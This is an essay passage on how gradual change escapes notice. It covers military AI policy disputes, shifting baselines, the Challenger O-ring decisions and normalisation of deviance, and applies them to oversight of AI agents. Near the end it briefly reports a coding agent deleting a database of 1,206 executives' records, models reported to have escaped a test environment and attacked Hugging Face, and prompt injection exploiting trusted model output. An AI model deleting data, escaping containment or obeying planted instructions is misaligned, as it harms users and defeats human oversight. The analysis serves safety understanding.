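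Maven had the opposite effect at Google, one of its contractors. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). In their letter, quoted in part in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the employees asked Google to promise never to build warfare technology. Google said it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published its *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, a narrower commitment than the employees had sought. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in a statement quoted in AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) that the company would go on working with the military in "many other areas", such as cybersecurity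 and training.

The first step almost certainly caused the second in this case, because the petition named Maven. However, the result was a restriction that applied only to Google, and the Pentagon carried on with other contractors.

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. It kept a ban on using its models to harm people or develop weapons, and said the new wording would allow national-security work such as cybersecurity tools. Google's pledge is unlikely to have made this easier, since a rival's promise to avoid weapons should, if anything, have encouraged caution. Maven may have helped indirectly, by giving the Pentagon experience of buying commercial AI, but a common cause is more likely. Language models had recently become good enough for office and intelligence work, and governments wanted them. The U.S.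 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) dates American defense and intelligence agencies' use of Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to 2024 as well.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, including the clause on weapons. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They seem to be describing a common cause, since rivalry between countries pushes every American company towards military work whether or not the others have moved. Rivalry between companies, however, lets one company's step make the next more likely. When one starts selling to the military, a competitor that still refuses gives up contracts and influence, so refusing becomes harder. By February 2025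 Google could see its competitors taking this work. OpenAI's change may therefore have made Google's easier, but the executives' explanation does not establish this, and there is no comparable company that faced the same international rivalry but whose competitors had not already moved.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dealings with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, grew in a series of steps. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for military customers had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign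 intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed. The clearance fits Volokh's first mechanism because the department did not have to repeat the vetting each time it wanted a new use.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

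The evidence that Anthropic led to the demand by loosening its terms is weak. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that an "any lawful use" clause go into every contract under which the department buys AI services, so a supplier that had never loosened its terms would have faced the same demand. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* relays reports that the demand instead followed a query from Anthropic about how the military had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The query may have made the dispute worse, but it cannot have started it, because the operation took place in January 2026 and, according to the court's chronology, the department had made its demand the previous autumn.

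The war between the United States and Iran probably made the confrontation worse too. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that the confrontation peaked on the eve of the war. But the war does not explain a demand made months earlier.

There is better evidence that the choices of other companies mattered. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that the department had many other vendors, which had never raised them. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. A department with several willing suppliers can insist on its terms more easily than a department with one. The same mechanism therefore works between companies, although we can't tell from Hegseth's remark how much any single company's change, such as Google's in 2025,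 contributed.

Attitudes are harder to trace. Hegseth's January order dismissed earlier ideas of responsible AI as "utopian idealism", far from the caution of 2018, but a new administration could have brought that view with it. There was also still opposition inside the companies. The docket published in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity. People had not simply grown used to military AI, and these steps were too public for tolerance of small changes to explain much.

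### Refusals and reversals

Anthropic kept to its refusal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. The department held that the military decides how to fight, within the law, and that no private supplier should have a veto. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

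Two courts then disagreed about the label, which the government had applied under two separate laws. In August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the department considered authorized, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge saw no legitimate concern of that kind, as Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic* reported. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit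 Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government had opposed the request.

The refusal is a counterexample to the idea that giving up some limits means giving up all of them. Both prohibitions had been in Anthropic's military terms from the start, and they stayed there while the company loosened or offered to drop most of the rest. It is less clear how far they constrained the military. They were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. The department could also turn to another company. Google's pledge had similar limits, and Google withdrew it after less than seven years.

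The military's own limits matter more here, and one of the most important appears to have held so far. The encyclopedia article on *Project Maven* says the system reportedly does not fire on targets it has chosen itself. The military said in 2026 that it was using advanced AI tools against Iran and that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That statement does not show how carefully those people check before they decide.

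Withdrawing a permission also becomes harder as people come to rely on it. The Pentagon continued to use Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran after the order to stop using it, according to a Washington Post account quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, which described the model as "deeply embedded" in military systems. At the time, Claude was the only AI model authorized to handle classified information, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, and staff reached it through systems such as Maven. Authorizing Claude and building it into these systems had made further use easier, but had also made the model harder to remove.

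Opposing every first step would avoid this, but it would also block useful ones. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, where a useful A fails because too many of its potential supporters fear B. His remedy is to make B difficult in advance. A city that wants street cameras but not face recognition could buy cameras that are incompatible with it, and a retailer could give its agent a connection that can read orders but not change them. A constitutional right can do the same for legislation, because people who trust the courts to block a total ban have less reason to fight a modest rule. Anthropic's two prohibitions worked a little like this, since keeping them let the company give way on most other uses. A statute prohibiting the same uses would bind every supplier, so the department could not get around it by changing vendors. A company could also agree to a first military contract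 with less fear of what it would be asked to accept in the next one.

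## Why gradual change escapes notice

Most expansions in what AI systems can do or are allowed to do attract far less attention than the military use of AI, which set off petitions, resignations and lawsuits. When an office lets its AI agent read one more folder, nobody protests, and a year later even the person who approved the change may not remember what the agent could do before. Two ideas from environmental writing help explain why such changes go unnoticed.

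### Forgetting the old state and accepting the new one

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out that experts were judging depleted fish stocks against the stocks they had known at the start of their own careers. If a stock shrinks by 30% during each of three careers, each scientist sees a loss of 30%, but the total loss is about two-thirds. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome, in which people's idea of what is normal changes with conditions without their noticing. A monthly report with a rolling baseline can hide the same loss, but someone chose that baseline and can choose another.

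Creeping normality is the process by which people accept a large change because it happens in small steps. The geographer Jared Diamond used the term in his 2005 book *Collapse*. In 1995 he had asked why the people of Easter Island would cut down their last tree, and suspected that the forest had vanished slowly over decades. This was a guess, since nobody knows what the islanders noticed or minded.

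A shifting baseline means people no longer know what the earlier state was, whereas under creeping normality they may still know but have stopped objecting. Suppose the manager of the accounts office leaves after the sixth grant. The successor finds an agent that reads the mail and pays small bills, and assumes it has always done so. Had the old manager stayed another year, they might have remembered every grant but no longer minded. A written list of the agent's first-day permissions would correct the successor's mistake, but the old manager would learn nothing new from it.

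Neither process is always harmful. A shifted baseline can also hide improvement, as when an office forgets how often its first agent misread invoices. Acceptance may be sensible if the agent has paid a thousand bills correctly. Looking further back isn't always more accurate. Fisheries scientists use historical catches to estimate how far a stock has fallen, but old stories of abundant fish can be unreliable, and a manager's memory of how carefully the office once supervised its agent may be too.

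### The frog in the pot

The usual illustration of both ideas is a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays and dies in cool water that is slowly heated. The story has some basis in nineteenth-century physiology. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz, looking for the location of the soul, heated frogs in water. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed put, while an intact one tried to escape. A. Heinzmann in 1872 and Carl Fratscher in 1875 heated theirs much more slowly and reported that even intact frogs stayed. In 1888 William Sedgwick attributed the conflicting results to the different heating rates.

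| Experiment | Heating | Approximate rate per minute | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goltz, 1869 | 17.5 to 56 °C in about 10 minutes | 3.8 °C | The intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C |
| Heinzmann, 1872 | About 21 to 37.5 °C in 90 minutes | 0.18 °C | The frog did not try to escape |
| Fratscher, 1875 | About 20 to 37 or 38 °C in some 2¼ hours | 0.12 °C | Two frogs stayed and eventually stopped breathing |

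Fratscher also turned up the flame under a third frog, which became agitated and tried to get out.

Modern biologists reject the story of the boiling frog. A frog cannot heat or cool itself as a mammal does, so it controls its temperature by moving, and one that sat still in dangerous heat would not survive long in the wild. The zoologist Victor Hutchison described experiments in which the water warms by about 1 °C a minute and the frog grows more and more active, then jumps out if it can. A frog dropped into boiling water dies rather than jumping out, so that part of the story is also wrong.

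Hutchison's heating rate was several times faster than Heinzmann's or Fratscher's, so the result doesn't quite refute theirs. Researchers in São Paulo came closer in 2018, when they warmed bullfrogs in a dry container at between 0.17 and 0.87 °C a minute. All fifteen normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the heating rate made no difference to that temperature. Eight of fifteen severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died. None of these modern tests warmed frogs as slowly as Fratscher did, but the normally hydrated bullfrogs behaved as if they had a fixed temperature threshold. These experiments can't show whether people do the same.

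### How quickly people get used to unusual weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how long unusual weather remains worth mentioning. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week contained weather words. They compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same county and time of year. Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, the researchers could check whether people who had already lived through several unusual years commented less than people who had not.

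People commented more than usual on unusual temperatures at first, but they stopped doing so for unusual cold once it had returned every year for more than five years. The results were consistent with people judging temperatures against the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the years from two to four years back.

People stopped remarking on extreme temperatures even though those temperatures still lowered their mood. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures made them more negative even after five to ten years of exposure. If people had stopped remarking on the cold because warmer coats and better-insulated houses kept it from bothering them, this effect should have faded.

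The researchers also applied their estimate to forty climate simulations with high greenhouse gas emissions. The United States becomes much hotter by 2100 when measured against a fixed baseline of 1981–2010. Against the moving baseline, a typical year is only slightly warmer than people expect, and about a quarter of years are cooler than expected.

Posting is an imperfect measure of noticing, since someone can notice a hot week without posting about it. The estimate of two to eight years comes from cold weather because the figures for hot weather were less precise. The study also covers only average temperatures, and floods or wildfires may be harder to get used to. Still, the separate check on mood is a good model for other subjects. If complaints about an agent fall, its users may have fewer problems or may have stopped mentioning them, and distinguishing the two requires a separate count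 of the problems.

### The same trend as temperatures and as frozen lakes

A graph covering many years brings the earlier ones back into view, but its effect depends on what it plots. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told American volunteers about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a two-level graph of whether the lake had frozen over each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the two in each pair showed equally strong trends.

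Of the 799 people recruited, 766 passed the attention checks. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who saw the lake rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The journal version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference of *d* = 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. Here *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a value of 0.40 means that a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. This moderate effect appeared again in a test with 247 volunteers and records from five real lakes, where the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

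The people who saw the lake data also thought the town's temperature had risen more than the people who saw the temperatures did. A second experiment suggests a reason. The researchers asked 398 volunteers whether the data contained a point where the pattern changed. In the lake group 73% saw one, compared with 56% in the temperature group, although the trend in both was steady. A statistical model the researchers built to detect sudden shifts tended to make the same error. Temperatures vary a lot from year to year, which hides a slow rise. A lake either freezes or doesn't, so a few ice-free winters close together look like an abrupt, lasting change.

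Part of the lake graph's effect therefore comes from an illusion. Sympathy for the skaters may also contribute. In a further test, less emotional labels on the same two-level graph weakened the effect when the trend was faint, but not when it was clear. The temperature group's average rating was still above the middle of the scale, which suggests that people can recognise a gradual change when they see eighty years of it on one page. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually experience such changes a year at a time, which their experiments did not test.

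### Judging a case by the cases around it

A person's idea of what counts as a problem can also change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% kept the same standard throughout.

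Warnings did not prevent the shift, and neither did an instruction to be consistent or an offer of $10 to the five most consistent students. In a version where 48 students judged computer-generated faces, people began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening ones became rare. Students playing members of an ethics board began to reject ambiguous research proposals they would have passed before, as they saw fewer and fewer unethical ones.

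When an agent's permissions gradually expand, the reverse would happen more often, with risky requests becoming common. Levari and colleagues also tested this direction. When they raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. By analogy, a manager who receives many requests to spend money might stop regarding an email to a supplier as risky. But only 22 students provided usable data, and the researchers tested this direction only with dots.

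In another version of the experiment, the blue dots became rare gradually for some students and all at once for others, and the effect was about the same size. The students' standard depended on how common the blue dots were, not on how quickly that changed, so the experiment is weaker evidence about slowness than it may seem. A firm could have this problem even if it had introduced all its agent's permissions in a single day.

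Rarity also does not always make people stricter. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how experts and novices identify cancerous blood cells, people looking for something rare typically report it less often. Feedback after each answer can determine whether they report it more or less often. Levari's questions had no objectively correct answers, so nobody could have given such feedback. People who approve an agent's requests often lack feedback too, because they may never learn whether a particular approval was wise.

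Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, doubt that the effect is universal. They cite experiments in which it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that social expectations play a part. They also trained a small neural network on a similar task, and it shifted the other way, missing 39% of the cases in one category when that category became rare. Such a tiny network is weak evidence of how a modern language model would behave as a reviewer, but the result is a reason not to assume that automated reviewers drift as people do.

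### The evidence on gradual misconduct

Until recently, Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009) was the obvious paper to cite here. It reported four laboratory studies in which people accepted others' cheating more readily when it grew slowly than when it began abruptly. In the first, 76 people looked at pictures of jars of pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the contents. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%.

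The jars held about $10. One group saw honest estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other saw estimates rise by 40 cents a round to the same level, and the last six rounds were identical for both groups. Approvers earned 4% of any estimate they accepted, or 56 cents on $14. They also had a one-in-ten chance of being checked and fined $5 for a false approval, an average loss of 50 cents, so honesty and dishonesty paid about equally well.

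With steps of 40 cents, estimates passed the 10% limit around the fourth round, so people in the slow group could have signed several false statements before the other group saw its first. This leaves unclear whether they kept signing because they failed to notice the change or because they did not want to contradict themselves. Gino and Bazerman argued that failure to notice explained at least part of the result.

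There are now much stronger reasons to set the paper aside. Harvard investigated Francesca Gino's work and concluded that she "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers, according to The Atlantic. She denies any wrongdoing. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, and Harvard's conclusion does not show that anyone falsified its data. But Max Bazerman, her only co-author on the paper, answered questions about it for Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from. He said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of its studies, that he never had the raw data, and that he lacks what he would need to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original finding, and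 that he no longer stands by the paper's claims.

A second line of research concerns people's own cheating. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, report four studies with several rounds each and conclude that small transgressions make larger ones more likely. They attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why their own standards do not apply, such as "everyone does it" or "nobody got hurt". Cheating escalated less when the researchers first put people in a cautious frame of mind. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one experiment in which thinking about risks and bad outcomes just before the opportunity was enough to prevent cheating. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, report six experiments in which repeated dishonest acts could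 turn into continuous dishonesty.

Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, tested the idea on bribery and found the opposite. In their first study, 86 students each played the head of a construction firm bidding for public contracts worth $120,000. Some could bribe the official straight away with a private holiday, which secured an advantage in all later rounds. Others could first offer a banquet, for a smaller advantage, and then the holiday, at the same total cost. The odds that a student would go as far as the holiday were 4.82 times higher when they could offer it straight away, a figure that Jacobs quotes from the paper in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. For example, if 20% of students had reached the holiday by way of the banquet, about 55% would have offered it straight away.

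Three further studies, two of which used real money to raise the stakes, gave similar results. The participants knew what they were doing, since they consistently rated the larger bribe as less moral. In Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, two of the researchers suggest that people may find it easier to excuse a single bad act than a series, because each further act again threatens their image of themselves as honest. The researchers leave open other explanations, such as a feeling of finally getting what one deserves.

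These findings can all be true, because Gino and Bazerman studied what observers tolerate, while the other studies looked at what people do themselves. A person who has already cheated a little may well cheat more, but a person who must cheat twice to get a reward may not start. Still, the general claim that people fail to notice misconduct when it grows slowly has lost its best-known experimental support, and the later studies do not replace that support.

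### From weather and cheating to AI

None of these experiments with people concerned permissions for AI systems, and changes to AI systems are often announced, unlike a gradual change in the weather. AI companies give new models names and release dates, and often describe new features and settings in published notes, so anyone who wants to know the earlier state can frequently look it up. These records may not do much to prevent forgetting, because they help only the people who consult them. Temperature records are public too, and Moore's Twitter users still seem to have judged the weather by the last few years. Release notes also tend to list what has changed since the previous version, so a customer could read every one of them and never see a comparison with the first version.

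Changes in permissions are probably easier to notice than changes in capability. An agent is either allowed to pay an invoice without asking or it isn't, just as a lake is either frozen or not. Capability usually changes more like winter temperature, with each model handling slightly longer tasks and making slightly fewer mistakes than the last. Liu's results suggest that people would take a capability trend more seriously if a company reported it in yes-or-no terms, such as whether the agent can close the month's accounts without help. But readers might then imagine a sudden leap where progress had been steady. Clearer reporting also wouldn't show whether a small change is real or noise in the tests.

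The estimate of two to eight years is for weather and should not be applied to AI agents. People can compare one January with another only once a year, while an office worker may use an agent fifty times a day, so expectations about agents could change within months or even weeks. Staff turnover would speed this up, because new employees have no earlier version of the agent to compare with the current one. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

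The research on cheating applies least here. A manager who lets an agent email suppliers has usually done nothing wrong, so neither moral disengagement nor the wish to feel honest explains much. Fatigue may also make people pay less attention after the hundredth approval prompt, but that could happen even if every prompt were for the same thing.

Researchers could easily run an experiment on permissions themselves. They could ask one set of firms to grant the accounts office's six permissions a week apart and another set to grant them all at once, and compare how many firms in each set granted everything. They could then ask each manager to list from memory what the agent may do unasked, show them the full list and ask whether they would agree to it today. Managers would have lost track if they left items out and objected when they saw them, while those who remembered everything and still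 approved would have accepted the change. The researchers would need the agent's record of errors to judge whether those managers were right to accept it.

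## Normalisation of deviance

A written baseline helps people who would otherwise forget where they started, but it helps less when people know the limit and keep finding reasons to accept the latest breach. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

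Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes engineers who find that equipment has not performed as its design predicted. They regard this as a sign of possible danger, analyse it, and then reinterpret it in an official decision as acceptable. The process can repeat:

1. Something departs from a rule or a design requirement.
2. No disaster follows.
3. The people responsible revise their idea of acceptable risk to include what happened.
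4. A larger departure occurs, and they judge it by the revised idea.

Vaughan thinks the first acceptance of an anomaly matters most because it sets a precedent. A manager told her that after the first one, "You can't go back." Each later decision seemed routine to the people making it, and they saw the overall direction only in hindsight.

The fisheries scientists Pauly described had a shifting baseline because they had never known the earlier stocks. The people in Vaughan's account, by contrast, can look up the rule, and they often cite it in the document that excuses the departure. Patient Safety Learning's *Diane Vaughan’s theory of the normalisation of deviance* adds that insiders stop regarding the behaviour as deviant, although it goes beyond what their own safety rules allow.

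### Damage to the O-rings

The shuttle's two booster rockets were made of stacked steel segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. The secondary ring was meant to hold if the primary ring failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 test, pressure opened the joint slightly, although the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable".

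The shuttle flew anyway, and the damage began with its second flight.

| Date | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas eats 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary ring | The review before the next flight does not mention it |
| December 1982 | Marshall accepts that the secondary ring may not seal once the joint opens | NASA reclassifies the joint as lacking a reliable backup, then waives its rule requiring one |
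| February 1984 | Gas erodes primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculates that erosion cannot exceed 0.090 inches and notes that a ring sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas gets past primary rings and heat reaches a secondary ring | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring never seals and loses 0.171 inches; the secondary ring is eroded too | Marshall imposes a launch constraint, then waives it for every later flight |

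The loss of 0.171 inches was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation had assumed the primary ring would seal. He believed a stronger leak test before launch would ensure that it did. But the test forced air through the joint, which blew holes in the putty and gave hot gas a path to the ring. As NASA raised the test pressure in the joints at the rocket nozzles from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Both NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could contribute to erosion. Vaughan says that by mid-1985 the frequent damage reassured engineers because they had predicted it.

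A launch constraint was supposed to hold up flights until someone solved the problem or showed that it would not recur. Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although the company was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell told the Commission he drafted the request "because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, an entry in Marshall's tracking system recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

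### The evening before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing the joint with it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In a bench test the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

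Someone on the call objected that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern and said he couldn't. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but said he would not launch against it. Mulloy protested that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones.

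Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation against launching. Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night he and his colleagues had looked for proof that the motor would fail and had found none. Nobody told the two senior NASA officials above Marshall in the launch chain about the dispute.

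Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but the archives changed her mind. The engineers who objected that night had recommended flying with damaged rings in earlier years. If managers had believed the launch was unsafe, they could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. She concluded that they had made a mistake while following every NASA launch rule. The Commission is harder on them because NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall had not done so. Still, both accounts describe departures that mostly went through official channels. A waiver is a legitimate way to make an exception to a requirement, although the Commission found no record of one for Challenger's last flight.

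### The flights without damage

During the teleconference, the managers compared the temperatures of flights on which O-rings were damaged. Damage had occurred in the field joints, which connect the booster segments, on seven flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. A clear relation between temperature and damage appears only when the flights without damage are included.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without |
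|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The Commission reported damage on three of twenty warm flights, but the table omits one of the twenty because its boosters sank and their records are missing. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would be 1 in 253.

The pattern is less striking if nozzle joints are included. Ten of the nineteen warm flights then had some damage, and the probability of the same pattern arising by chance rises to about 11%. But Thiokol already thought the field joints posed the greater danger, which was a reason to look at them separately. All four cold flights also came after NASA raised the pressure of the leak test in the field joints. Of the fifteen flights after that change, all four cold ones and two of the eleven warm ones had field-joint damage, so the change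 does not account for the pattern. The Commission put the temperature of Challenger's joints at 31°F, 22 degrees lower than on any previous flight, and none of these data show what would happen at that temperature.

A company that investigates only its agent's failures can make the same mistake. If the agent fails on four of 400 short tasks and four of ten long ones, the failure rates are 1% and 40%. But task length would seem irrelevant to a company that looked only at the eight failures.

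### What a clean record can show

Twenty-four safe returns sound like strong evidence that a shuttle is safe. Suppose that each flight has the same unknown chance *p* of disaster, independent of the others. The chance of *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean runs are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

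For the 24 flights before Challenger, the bound is about 12%, or one disaster in every eight or nine launches. The true rate was probably much lower. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, along with their crews. At that rate, 24 safe flights in a row have a 70% chance, so NASA's early record was unsurprising.

People can come to trust AI agents on much shorter records. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) retells the case of an investor who was building a product with a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent worked well enough for eight days, then deleted the records of 1,206 executives on the ninth. After eight days without a disaster, the upper bound on the chance of one is still 31% a day by the exact formula.

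The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. A player who survives one pull of the trigger and spins the cylinder again faces the same odds as before. The comparison slightly overstates the case, because the player knows how many bullets there are, while NASA did not know its failure rate and could learn from each safe return. But NASA was also learning from the damage. A safe landing after a primary ring fails is evidence of greater risk than a safe landing with both rings intact, even though neither adds to a count of disasters.

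The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the trials. An agent's record on a hundred invoices from familiar suppliers is weak evidence of how it would handle a forged one, just as launches in mild weather were weak evidence of how a launch would go on a freezing morning.

### Drift under pressure

NASA had persuaded Congress to back the shuttle by saying it would largely pay for itself, so the programme's survival came to depend on meeting the launch schedule. Vaughan thinks nobody had to tell the engineers this. In a 1997 paper, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general model of how such pressure affects everyday work.

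In Rasmussen's model, people adjust how they do their jobs within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from the financial boundary by asking for efficiency, and staff move away from the workload boundary by finding easier methods. Together, they move work towards the boundary where accidents happen, without intending to. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may not know where that boundary is until they cross it.

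Backups can make that boundary harder to find. Rasmussen pointed out that when a system has several layers of protection, a person can breach one with no visible effect, because the others still hold. On the April 1985 flight, a primary ring failed completely, the secondary ring held, and the crew came home. Nobody knew about the failure until engineers took the joint apart in June.

The accounts office faces both of Rasmussen's pressures. Approving every email takes effort and delays cost money, while the benefit of careful approval is usually that nothing goes wrong. Rasmussen's model predicts the direction of drift, but not how fast an office will drift or whether it will stop well short of trouble. Opposing pressure, such as from an auditor or an angry supplier, can also push the office back.

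### AI agents

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Its central argument, quoted by Willison (2025), is that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has planted text for them to read (prompt injection), yet companies let model output trigger consequential actions. This usually goes well, so they become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

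The rule of three is particularly unreliable for attacks, because attackers choose when to try. If one email in a thousand contains a planted instruction, an agent that reads a thousand emails has a 37% chance of never meeting one. In that case, its clean record would be no evidence of how it handles planted instructions. Attackers may also wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing.

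Rehberger's argument is plausible, but the passages Willison quotes do not show that companies began with a strict rule and loosened it after a period without incidents. Some may have trusted model output from the start, which would be careless but not normalisation of deviance. To tell the two apart, we would need a firm's successive security rules and its reasons for changing them, like the records Vaughan found at NASA.

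Willison had a related worry that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm in public. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI said two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The incident made headlines, but it was a different kind of failure from prompt injection.

Some users of coding agents now skip approvals altogether, but an approval rule can also stop being effective while everyone follows it. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It often halted with an obscure error message, and the operator had to press P to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to pressing the key, in some cases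 hundreds of times a day. The machine gave six patients massive overdoses, three of them fatal, and one operator restarted it several times during a real malfunction.

### When accepting a departure is reasonable

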